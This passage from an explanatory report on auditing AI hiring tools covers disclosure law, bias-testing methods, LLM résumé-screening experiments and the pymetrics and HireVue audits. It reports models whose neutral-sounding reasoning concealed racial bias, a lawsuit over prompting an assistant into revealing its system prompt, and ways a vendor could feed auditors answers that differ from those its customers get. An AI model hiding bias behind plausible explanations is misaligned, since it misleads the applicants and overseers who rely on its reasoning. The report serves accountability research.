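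The vendor must describe this work, including its labelling procedures and tests for discriminatory effects, in technical documentation that it keeps for ten years. A vendor that trained its model on the label "advanced to interview" would have to record that choice.

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities, regulators that check whether products comply with the law. Under Article 74, a vendor must give them full access to its documentation and its training, validation and testing datasets, as far as their work requires. They may inspect the datasets remotely, for example through a secure connection to the vendor's systems. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the other evidence or found it insufficient.

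Under Article 78, officials may request only strictly necessary data, must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, and must delete the data when they no longer need them. A vendor therefore can't refuse access merely because its labels are secret, but a competitor shouldn't learn what the labels are.

This arrangement addresses most of the vendors' objections to publication, but it depends heavily on regulators having staff who can analyse a hiring model and time to choose which ones to examine. Vendors of hiring tools can certify their own compliance without an outside auditor, so an inspection might be the first time anyone independent sees the data. National bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documentation, and can ask for technical tests if it isn't enough. Researchers and journalists can't do either, and the public database of high-risk systems will give them only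 short descriptions of each system's data and logic.

Employers that control a high-risk system's automatically generated logs must keep them for at least six months. Many hiring disputes last longer than that. The logs also don't have to include applicants' race, so a regulator with full access to the training data might still be unable to calculate an impact ratio by race.

Older tools may also be exempt, because the Act will apply to high-risk systems on the market before the start date only if their design later changes significantly. A vendor that retrains a model each year on new job applications could argue that the model's design has stayed the same.

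### State laws in the US

California's civil-rights rules instead address the risk that records may no longer exist when an auditor asks for them. Since October 2025, employers have had to keep applications, selection criteria and "automated-decision system data" for four years. The data include a tool's inputs and outputs, and any data used to develop or customise the tool for a particular employer. This could cover the training records for a model trained on one employer's staff, like those pymetrics built, but it probably doesn't cover the data behind a standard product that a vendor sells to everyone.

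The rules don't open these files to the public. California's Civil Rights Department or a litigant would have to demand them, and the employer could ask for a protective order. The rules, which are separate from the state's privacy rules on automated decisions, will matter more if the EEOC ends the federal duty to keep selection records by race and sex.

California also treats evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a discrimination claim. Connecticut's SB 5, signed in May 2026, takes a similar approach. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state's human-rights commission may consider such testing, but an employer can't escape liability by saying that an automated tool made the decision. These provisions give companies a reason to test their tools and disclose good results, but less reason to disclose bad ones.

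From October 2027, Connecticut will also require fuller notices about automated tools, including each tool's purpose and trade name, the categories of data it assesses and how it assesses them. The trade name would help an auditor find other employers that use the same product. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs had to go to court to learn which employers had used Workday's AI features.

Illinois has required notices about AI since January 2026 and forbids its discriminatory use in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An applicant who gets a notice learns that there may be something to investigate but doesn't receive the evidence.

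Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further. It would have required developers to give employers summaries of the types of data used to train high-risk systems, and let the state's attorney general demand documentation while protecting trade secrets. Legislators postponed the act to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect with SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026. Auditors therefore can't rely on the 2024 act's disclosure duties, though many guides for employers still describe them.

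### Can federal law override these rules?

Congress has not passed a law on AI in hiring that overrides state or city rules. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, including any that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, but a successful lawsuit could.

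Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The Justice Department might argue that some state rules, like disparate-impact liability, push employers to adjust results by race. That argument would be harder to make against California's recordkeeping rule or New York City's rule that employers publish ratios, since neither requires an employer to change whom it hires. xAI's case against AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, may be a better guide to the free-speech objection.

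### Proposals for wider disclosure

Costa and colleagues propose that employers publish "algorithmic transparency reports" about their hiring software, using information that vendors would have to supply. The reports would answer questions such as:

- How did the company collect the training data, and what are the demographics of the people in it?
- What types of labels does it use, who assigned them, and could that person's values have affected them?
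- How do scores differ between protected groups?
- Do recruiters use the output consistently, and does it feed into another model?

The answers to the first two questions would give an auditor information that Local Law 144 leaves out. The reports would omit details of the model itself to protect vendors. Costa and colleagues compare this to asking what fuel a vehicle uses, which indicates whether it is a car or an aeroplane without revealing how the engine works. The comparison is fair for a general description of the labels, but weaker for a vendor whose main advantage is having found an unusual source of data.

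They also want the Defend Trade Secrets Act amended so that learning something from such a report is not an "improper means" of obtaining a secret. This would probably change little, because information a company has published is no longer secret. A vendor's stronger objection would be that forced publication unconstitutionally takes its property, and amending the act could not settle that. The proposal also relied on the EEOC adding the reports to the Uniform Guidelines, which the agency now plans to rescind, so Congress or the states would have to act instead.

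In *The Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring*, Ajunwa (2021) proposes requiring internal and external audits and making employers keep records of job applications. She compares this to existing US rules on workplace safety and corporate accounts. Employers whose systems had been externally audited could display a "Fair Automated Hiring Mark". She also suggests that unions negotiate over which data employers may use.

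Cost is an obvious objection to both proposals. Some New York employers stopped using automated tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That could leave applicants worse off if recruiters are more biased than the software. But a vendor could answer most of Costa and colleagues' questions once for a standard product and give every customer the same text. Models built for individual employers would cost more, since each would need its own answers.

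Companies could also game the audits. A vendor that is allowed to choose its own test data can try several datasets and publish only the best ratios. It could also change auditors until one approves. Regulators could reduce this by specifying the data, for example every application in the past 12 months, and by choosing some of the auditors themselves.

Experience with Local Law 144 suggests that empty compliance is the most serious problem. A certification mark based on audits like HackerRank's would reassure applicants without telling them much. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register each audit with the regulator before using a tool, keep old audits online, identify the tool's version and show how missing data could change the results. These steps would be fairly cheap and would expose many of the faults the researchers found, but wouldn't show whether the labels were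 any good.

A vendor could at least state in a transparency report where the labels came from. If it wrote that they came from its customers' recruiters, an auditor would know to ask whether those recruiters had followed any written criteria. But a vendor could also write "trained experts" when it had used recruiters' clicks, and a reader couldn't check the claim without comparing the report with the records. EU regulators will be able to do that from December 2027.

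## What can outsiders establish by testing the system themselves?

Outsiders without access to a vendor's records can sometimes test a hiring system by submitting applications and seeing how it responds. These tests can show that a system treats otherwise identical applicants differently, but not whether its training labels were biased. The four main methods test different parts of the hiring process.

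| Method | What the auditor does | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched applications | Sends employers applications that differ in one trait | The trait affects the outcome of the whole process | Whether software or a recruiter caused the difference |
| Direct queries | Gives test applicants to the scoring tool | The trait affects the tool's scores | How employers use the scores |
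| Tests of the underlying language model | Gives a general language model résumés and hiring instructions | The trait affects that model's answers to those instructions | Whether the vendor's product behaves the same way |
| Observation | Applies for real jobs and records each step | What employers ask, and sometimes whose software they use | How the system scores the answers |

### Matched applications

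In a matched-application test, a researcher writes equally good applications for fictitious people, randomly assigns them names that suggest a race or sex, and compares how many callbacks each group gets. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the names must have affected the decisions.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two well-known experiments of this kind. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that applicants with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap of 1.6 points from about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies.

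The method tests the whole process from application to callback. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that testing a hiring tool can give a different result from measuring the outcomes of the process around it. Suppose a tool passes 40% of men and 20% of women. Of those who pass, recruiters then call back a quarter of the men and half of the women. Both groups have a callback rate of 10%, so the test shows no difference, even though the tool's impact ratio is 0.5.

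Recruiters can also discriminate among applicants whom the software scored equally. The timing of a rejection may help show whether it came from the software or a recruiter, as when Derek Mobley received one outside business hours, within an hour of applying. But an employer can delay automatic rejections.

### How many applications does a test need?

Before starting, an auditor should work out how many applications it would take to distinguish a real gap from a chance one. If p1 and p2 are the two selection rates, the usual approximation is:

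n per group ≈ 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so when no gap exists, the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a gap of the expected size four times out of five.

- Rates of 27% and 18%: 7.84 × (0.1971 + 0.1476) / 0.0081 ≈ 334 per group
- Rates of 10% and 8%: 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0736) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,200 per group

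Selection rates of 10% and 8% have an impact ratio of 0.8, which is the four-fifths threshold. An auditor could need about 6,400 applications to detect a gap of that size. Sending that many fake applications to one employer would waste its recruiters' time and probably reveal the test.

Researchers usually spread their applications over many employers instead. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) reports on 36,880 applications sent in 2016 and 2017, four to each of 9,220 job postings. That is enough to measure discrimination across a labour market but not to test any one employer's software. Even the 83,000 applications to Fortune 500 companies come to only about 770 per company. Split into two equal groups, 770 applications could be enough to detect a difference between rates of 27% and 18%, but probably not between 10% and 8%.

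The formula assumes that the two groups contain different applications. An auditor usually needs far fewer applications if they can submit each one twice under different names and count how often the answer changes. Employers would notice duplicates, so this method works better on software.

### Upturn's applications to 15 employers

For *Essential Work*, Rieke, Janardan and colleagues at Upturn, a US nonprofit, applied for entry-level jobs such as cashier and warehouse worker at 15 large employers of hourly workers around Washington, D.C. They sent one application to each employer between early 2020 and March 2021, using one author's real name and date of birth. They recorded every step and the web traffic between their computer and the employer's site. They did not try to compare groups of applicants.

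The testers learned a lot about what employers asked. Thirteen of the 15 employers invited applicants to give their race and gender, and six asked about disability. Five gave personality tests. CVS, for instance, asked applicants to choose between questioning authority and always doing what a manager says. Many such questions had little apparent connection to the job. The tests used by Walmart and CVS had the same title and instructions, which suggests that they came from the same supplier.

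The researchers could sometimes identify a vendor from its branding or web traffic, but they could not see how any employer scored or ranked the answers, or which answers led to automatic rejection. Four employers invited the applicant to take a next step, and the others rejected the application or never followed up. Walmart said the applicant had failed its assessments but did not say which one.

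Rieke and colleagues concluded that outsiders can't fully assess these systems. One reason is that each employer chooses its own settings and can add tools from other vendors, so testing Workday's software at one company reveals little about how another company uses it.

Their experience also shows why matched applications are becoming harder to send. Two of the employers asked for a full Social Security number and two others asked for its last four digits, which a fictitious applicant doesn't have. An auditor could recruit real people instead, but they would differ from one another in more than the trait being tested.

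### Querying the tool directly

An auditor can test a hiring tool without involving a recruiter by querying it directly. The auditor gives the tool a set of applicants, changes one trait and compares the scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least this kind of access, because the results clearly come from the tool and the vendor doesn't have to reveal how it works. An auditor can also test a tool before any employer uses it and repeat the same test after an update. But the test can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

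Vendors usually sell scoring tools only to employers, so an auditor may need an employer's account. The staffing company ManpowerGroup has published a method that an auditor with such access could use. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, test a model that ranks résumés against a job description:

1. A language model writes résumés that contain no demographic information. Some of the candidates suit the job and others don't.
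2. It then produces versions that each add one signal, such as sex, age or disability, while keeping the qualifications the same.
3. The ranking model scores every version against the job description.
4. The auditor checks how far each signal moves a candidate's score and rank, and whether it moves anyone on or off the shortlist.

Including unsuitable candidates lets the auditor see whether a signal wrongly promotes people as well as whether it wrongly demotes them.

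In a demonstration with 100 candidates and five jobs, nine altered versions of the résumés produced only small changes in scores and shortlists. Two other measures, one of changes in rank and one of how well the ranking put suitable candidates first, gave borderline results. One of the borderline results was for the neutral résumés, which had no demographic signal, so it can't be evidence of bias. Yashwant and colleagues conclude that auditors should use several measures. But an auditor who uses dozens will find some worrying results by chance, so the method includes a correction.

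The greatest risk is in the second step. If the language model makes the older candidate's résumé slightly less impressive while adding a date of birth, the difference in quality will look like age bias in the test results. Someone needs to compare the versions before the auditor relies on the scores.

### Testing the language model underneath

An auditor who can't access a vendor's product may be able to test the language model it is believed to use. Anyone can buy access to most of these models, so researchers have tested them much more often than they have tested hiring products.

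Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models answered "yes" or "no" on whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. It gave different answers within 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443:

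(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12%

A paired test needs roughly 7.84 times the share of pairs with different answers, divided by the square of the gap in selection rates. With 5.8% of pairs getting different answers and a gap of 2.12 percentage points, that is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0212², or about 1,000 pairs. If the selection rates were near 50%, a test using two groups of separate applicants would need about 8,700 people in each group to detect the same gap.

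Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps were small enough to be chance findings, given how many models the researchers tested. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The evidence about later models is strong, but that for the earlier generation comes from only one model.

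### Why the experiments disagree

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found much larger gaps in the same direction. With simple hiring prompts that told the model not to discriminate, they found little bias. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

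The prompts may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Gao and colleagues gave the models the company's name and location, but did not describe its culture or tell them to be highly selective. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which both teams tested, favoured Black names by only 0.37 points in Gao and colleagues' study. An auditor who doesn't know a vendor's instructions therefore can't predict the size of the gap in its product, even after identifying the model.

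Other studies have found bias in the opposite direction. Yashwant and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models that retrieved résumés reproduced many of the race and gender disparities found in older hiring software. Both results could be correct, because finding the résumés that best match a job is a different task from answering "yes" or "no" about one applicant.

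Test results can also depend on how the tester signals a trait such as race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models for medical, legal and salary advice in 14.8 million prompts. They indicated the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Names usually produced almost no average difference between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, the direction of the difference depended on the signal. The study did not test hiring decisions, but nearly all résumé experiments rely on names, and a model might react differently to the writing style of a cover letter.

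Removing names from résumés would not necessarily prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models could still favour one racial group. Their written reasoning sounded neutral, so an auditor who read only their explanations would have missed the bias. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps between groups to below 2.5% by changing the models' internal calculations, which outsiders can do only with models whose files are public.

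An average can also hide large differences for particular jobs. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that the model Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. If an employer's cut-off were 80, most of the first group would fail and most of the second would pass. But the study used ten combinations of ethnicity and sex, which allows 45 pairwise comparisons for each résumé, so one large gap is weak evidence of a general pattern.

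Finding no difference can be misleading too. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check whether their test could detect bias if it were there. An auditor could check by telling the model to favour one group and seeing whether the test detects it. If it doesn't, finding no difference in the real product is little evidence that the product is unbiased.

These experiments are most useful as warnings to vendors and employers. They show that a general-purpose model can treat candidates differently by race or sex under plausible hiring instructions. To prove that a particular product does so, an auditor would also need to know its model version, its instructions, and whether it removes names before using the model. The newest model Gao and colleagues tested dates from April 2026, and a vendor may have replaced it since.

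### Why changing names can miss disparate impact

A tool can ignore names and still disadvantage women. Suppose a résumé screener selects 30% of applicants without a career gap and nobody with one. Suppose also that 10% of the men and 40% of the women among the real applicants have a gap.

- Men selected: 90% × 30% = 27%
- Women selected: 60% × 30% = 18%
- Impact ratio: 18 / 27 ≈ 0.67

If a hiring tool ignores names, an auditor who submits each résumé under a man's name and a woman's name will get the same result both times and calculate a ratio of 1.0. This correctly shows that the tool doesn't react to names, but it doesn't measure disparate impact, because the test gave men and women the same number of career gaps.

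If the auditor sent 100,000 pairs of résumés, the estimate would be more precise but just as wrong. To correct it, the auditor would need test applicants who resemble the employer's real ones, including in how often men and women have résumé gaps. The employer's outcome logs are the best source for this, but an auditor who had those logs and the applicants' sex could measure the ratio without inventing applicants.

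Without the logs, the auditor could test career gaps directly. The test would show that a nine-month gap lowers an applicant's score, and national statistics might show that women are more likely to have one. Together these findings would justify an investigation, but the applicants for a particular job may not resemble the national population.

### Do more queries help more than inside access?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared three things a company or regulator could give an auditor: more queries, more computing power, and access to the model's internal calculations. They trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, then trained an auditing program to estimate how much each model's average predictions differed between two groups.

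| What the auditor gained | Reduction in the average error |
|---|---|
| More queries (up to 100), with a reasonably large auditing program | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| A larger auditing program, which needs more computing power | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| A view of the model's internal calculations | 0.01 to 0.03 |

A gap of 0.10 means that the groups' average predictions differ by ten percentage points. Goyal and colleagues explain that this gap is calculated entirely from the model's outputs, so looking inside the model adds little once the auditor has enough outputs.

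This result supports vendors who would rather let auditors run more tests than show them the model. But the experiment was much easier than a hiring audit. Each model had only five inputs, one of which was the person's group, whereas an auditor of a résumé screener often has to guess applicants' race. The auditing program had also learned from more than 1,000 similar models whose gaps the researchers already knew, a collection no hiring auditor has.

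"Access" in this study also did not include training data or labels, so the experiment didn't test how useful those records are.

### Can a vendor answer auditors differently from customers?

All these tests depend on the auditor seeing the same system as everyone else. A vendor could recognise an auditor from the account name, or from hundreds of nearly identical résumés arriving in an afternoon, and route those résumés to a more lenient model.

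Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect false answers. Using another 1,500 small models, they replaced some of each model's answers with its answer for a similar person who got the opposite result. They measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the auditing program received only "yes" or "no" answers, it scored about 0.5, however many queries it made.

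The improvement came from seeing inside the model. On average, the model's raw score added 0.08, the layer of calculations closest to the output 0.06, and the one closest to the input 0.05. Even with all of these, the average was only about 0.7. The false answers were designed to be hard to spot, so a careless vendor might be easier to catch. An auditor might also do somewhat better with a hiring tool that shows a detailed score than with one that only passes or fails people.

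A vendor could also answer an audit honestly and change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyses a company whose new model gives the same answers as before on every application the auditor tested, but different answers on others. If an auditor tested 668 applications, the vendor would have to preserve only those 668 answers, and an auditor who repeated the test with the same applications would find no change.

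A company could treat an auditor's test applications fairly and other applications differently. "Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?" proves that if the company's model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no way of choosing the test applications protects against this better than picking them at random. In the paper's experiments, the more flexible models were also harder to audit reliably. An auditor would do better to return unannounced with new applications, ideally through an ordinary customer's account.

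Neither study reports cheating by a hiring vendor, and a model can change after an audit for innocent reasons, such as a routine update. Whatever the reason, the published result no longer describes the tool that applicants face. An outsider can show that the model's answers have changed, but usually can't tell why.

### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

Testing a system without permission can create legal problems. Many websites' terms of service forbid fake accounts, automated queries or reverse engineering. A researcher who accepts these terms and breaks them risks losing the account and being sued for breach of contract.

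US researchers have also worried about criminal charges. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, researchers planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious employers and job seekers, which the sites' terms did not allow. In March 2020 a federal court in Washington, D.C., concluded that merely breaking a consumer website's terms was not a crime under the act. It dismissed the case because there was no longer a dispute to decide.

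The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to search a licence-plate database that he was allowed to use, though not for that purpose. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, and his motive was irrelevant.

These rulings make it fairly safe, under this act, to test a site where anyone can open an account. Using an employer's password without permission to reach a scoring tool is much riskier, because the vendor has closed that part of its system to the public. The Supreme Court left open whether a contract can close part of a system or whether it takes a technical barrier, such as a password. *Sandvig* was a trial court's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it.

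Neither ruling protects a researcher from a claim for breach of contract. Giving an employer a false Social Security number could also break other laws. An invented email address may belong to a real person. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), which describes tests of commercial AI systems with fictitious résumés, recommends using internet domains and phone numbers reserved for such purposes.

### When does testing become "improper means"?

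The Defend Trade Secrets Act allows reverse engineering but forbids acquiring a secret by improper means. In the main US case on collecting a website's answers in bulk, Compulife had an encrypted database of life insurance rates, and anyone could get individual quotes from it on the company's website. Competitors used a bot to collect an enormous number of quotes and put them on their own sites.

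In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that looking up a company's quotes by hand would generally be lawful, but that using software to copy a large part of its database might not be, because the collection could be a trade secret even though each quote was public (Proskauer, *Wholesale Scraping of Public Data May Be Trade Secret Misappropriation*, 2020). After a second trial, the court agreed that the company's competitors had used improper means, and they owed about $184,000 in compensation and $368,000 in punitive damages.

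In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman*, Judge Andrew Brasher wrote that scraping, the automated copying of data from websites, "may be perfectly legitimate" and cited a list of uses that included academic research and journalism (Brasher, 2024). But Compulife's competitors in this case had copied the order of its code so that their bot would work, and they took between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, enough to threaten Compulife's business.

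A hiring auditor who submits 668 applications and publishes two selection rates seems to be in a very different position, because the auditor has not rebuilt a database and isn't selling a rival product. But under the opinion, conduct can be improper without breaking any other law, so the opinion's limits are hard to predict. A vendor could still argue that the auditor deceived it by inventing applicants.

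Recent disputes over AI systems have not settled the matter. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued three competitors in 2025 and accused some of them of tricking the assistant into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions for how a language model should behave. An auditor might want to see the system prompt of a résumé screener built on a language model.

One competitor, Pathway Medical, replied that questioning a system through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering, as JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* explains. No court ruled on the argument:

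- **Pathway:** OpenEvidence dropped the suit after another defendant, Doximity, bought the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).
- **Veracity:** the two sides reached a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).
- **Doximity:** OpenEvidence withdrew its trade-secret claims but kept its claims for breach of contract, which survived a motion to dismiss, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*.

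The Veracity suit shows that the number of queries alone doesn't distinguish an audit from copying. As Steptoe reports, OpenEvidence alleged that Veracity had used just over 600 carefully chosen questions to build an imitation of its model. An auditor comparing selection rates of 27% and 18% would need slightly more queries than that. How the auditor uses the answers distinguishes the two better. In any case, OpenEvidence did not allege trade-secret theft in that suit.

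A researcher who has promised not to test the system may therefore face more risk from that promise than from trade-secret law. It is unclear whether breaking the promise makes otherwise lawful reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* calls this an open question for people who accept a service's terms and then extract its outputs in bulk.

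The EU Trade Secrets Directive allows people to learn a secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is available to the public. A researcher could rely on this to test a résumé-scoring website that anyone can use. But most hiring vendors sell only to employers, and an auditor who tests an employer's copy would be protected only if no valid contract term forbids the testing.

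## What can auditors verify under confidential or cryptographic access?

A vendor can let an auditor inspect its records without releasing them to anyone else. An auditor with this access doesn't need to invent applicants or break a website's terms, and may be able to read the training data and labels. But the public normally sees only the auditor's conclusions. To judge those conclusions, outsiders need to know who chose and paid the auditor, which records the auditor saw, and whether anyone checked that the records were genuine.

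| Method | Who must cooperate | What stays hidden | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with confidentiality terms | The company and the auditor | Whatever the contract lists, usually data and code | What the contract lets the auditor publish |
| Court-appointed neutral expert | The company, under a judge's order | The raw records, if the judge restricts them | What the expert says in open court or in a public report |
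| Secure room or server | The company or a neutral host | The records, which stay in the room or on the server | The results that the auditor may take out |
| Synthetic data | The company, which generates them | The real records | The auditor's results, or the artificial records themselves |
| Cryptographic proof | The company, which runs the proof software | The model and data, even from the auditor | One statement, such as "the impact ratio is at least 0.8" |

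A US federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, who gives the findings to both sides and whom either side can question under oath. Such an expert could collect outcome logs from ten employers that compete for the same staff and test one vendor's tool on all of them, without showing any employer the others' applicants. In *Mobley*, an outside administrator did a simpler version of this by checking the employers that applicants named against Workday's list. But appointing a neutral expert requires a lawsuit and a willing judge, and the expert normally couldn't see privileged bias tests either.

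Outside the courts, auditors usually rely on contracts. The audits of two hiring vendors in 2020 show how much the terms can vary.

### Northeastern's audit of pymetrics

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from Northeastern University inspected the code and data of pymetrics, the vendor of game-based tests, in summer 2020 to check whether the company's process worked as described. Pymetrics said it tested every model before release on past players who had stated their sex and race. The model had to reach an impact ratio of at least 0.8 both when the top half of players passed and when only the top 30% did. If pymetrics couldn't build a model that met this standard, it would not release one.

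The auditors investigated five questions:

- Did the code calculate impact ratios correctly?
- Did the models use race or sex as inputs?
- Could a client get a biased model past the tests by supplying bad data?
- Could pymetrics's own staff release a biased model, by mistake or on purpose?
- Did the company's way of cleaning its data distort the tests?

Pymetrics agreed to pay Northeastern University a $104,465 grant under their contract. Christo Wilson, who led the audit, and his colleagues report that all the money arrived before they delivered their findings, so pymetrics couldn't withhold payment over a bad result. They considered working for free but worried that this would set a precedent only well-funded auditors could follow. Wilson also promised not to take a job with a competitor. He published that promise, the contract and the budget on his *Algorithm Audits* page.

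Pymetrics put eight notebooks (files that combine code with its results) on a cloud server. One was the blank template its data scientists use for a new client. Six came from recent client projects, five of which pymetrics had picked at random. The last came with the data behind one client's model. Under the contract, these data covered roughly 50 to 200 of the client's top-performing employees, 10,000 other players for comparison and 8,000 players for the bias test. The data contained no names, and the team had to delete them within 24 hours of the project's end.

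The auditors found that the code calculated the ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial groups, and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They then tried to trick the system with manipulated data on a client's "top performers". In some cases the software removed the resulting bias, and in others it found no model that passed and the process stopped.

The auditors also found weaknesses. A pymetrics data scientist could technically upload a model without testing it. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable. Some groups had more missing data than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players. When the auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps for one model, it still met the four-fifths rule, even when only the top 20% passed.

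### What the pymetrics audit left out

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the audit's limits. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test intersectional groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to job performance, which they considered outside their expertise as computer scientists.

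The auditors therefore had the training data for one model, including which employees the client rated as top performers, but the audit's scope did not include checking whether those employees deserved the rating. The model could have passed every test in the audit even if a biased manager had chosen the top performers. Access to such labels helps auditors detect this kind of bias only if the audit's scope includes checking them.

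The auditors also couldn't establish whether the players in the bias test resembled the people who would later apply. Pymetrics gave them some reassuring evidence, including its own study of four clients, and said it retested models on real applicants, but the audit did not cover that retesting. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact in some positions, which shows that a sound test before release was not enough.

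Wilson and colleagues assumed that pymetrics had acted in good faith and that its files matched the system in use. They watched one of its data scientists build and release a model, which made deception less likely but did not rule it out. They kept their planned tests secret from the company but ran them on a server it had set up, so it could probably have recorded what they did. The auditors report that pymetrics did not try to find out about the tests, but a neutral host would have removed the doubt.

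Pymetrics had 30 days to review the findings before publication. It could start fixing problems and ask the auditors to remove proprietary information, but it could not edit their conclusions. The public version of the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), omits a detailed description of how pymetrics trains its models. The auditors direct readers to a less detailed account in the academic paper they wrote with four pymetrics employees. The auditors say the company did not materially write or change the audit's methods or results.

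### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, for an audit in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product, a ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. The software scored recorded interviews and games for eight qualities, such as adaptability. The employer then interviewed the highest scorers, rejected the lowest and had a person review the rest.

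ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a customer, a researcher, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It asked them how the software could fail and how that would affect them. It did not examine the training data or the code, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said the company had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the software affected people.

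ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also reported, based on HireVue's documentation rather than its own tests, that the models accurately predicted the scores trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. For the interviews, accuracy means agreement with human reviewers' scores, so if the reviewers scored candidates with certain accents too low, an accurate model would also score them too low. HireVue had compared the scores of native and non-native English speakers, but had not yet looked at regional accents.

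The interviews uncovered a problem that an impact ratio might not have shown. About 5% of videos contained too little speech for the software to score, so HireVue sent them to a person. The audit prompted HireVue to check these cases, and the company found that the rate of human review differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue began scoring those answers with software, which closed the gap. But equal rates of human review don't necessarily give candidates equal chances of an interview, and ORCAA did not report how the change affected anyone's score.

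ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word on which improvements it had made, and said so in the report.

### The dispute over HireVue's press release

HireVue (2021) announced the audit in a press release that quoted ORCAA's favourable conclusion. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, accused the company of misrepresenting a narrow audit as evidence that its assessments in general were unbiased. His article, reposted on a blog as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Low, 2021), pointed out that ORCAA had not examined the products that had drawn the most criticism, including models that predict job performance. He could not quote the report because downloading it required him to agree not to share it.

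HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied misrepresenting the audit, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. The company told The Markup that it had been open, because it made the report available and its press release specified that the audit covered one scenario. O'Neil declined to comment. Her colleague Jacob Appel suggested that the lack of legal standards for audits contributed to the problem. In its report, ORCAA praised HireVue for volunteering to be audited, since most companies never commission an independent audit.

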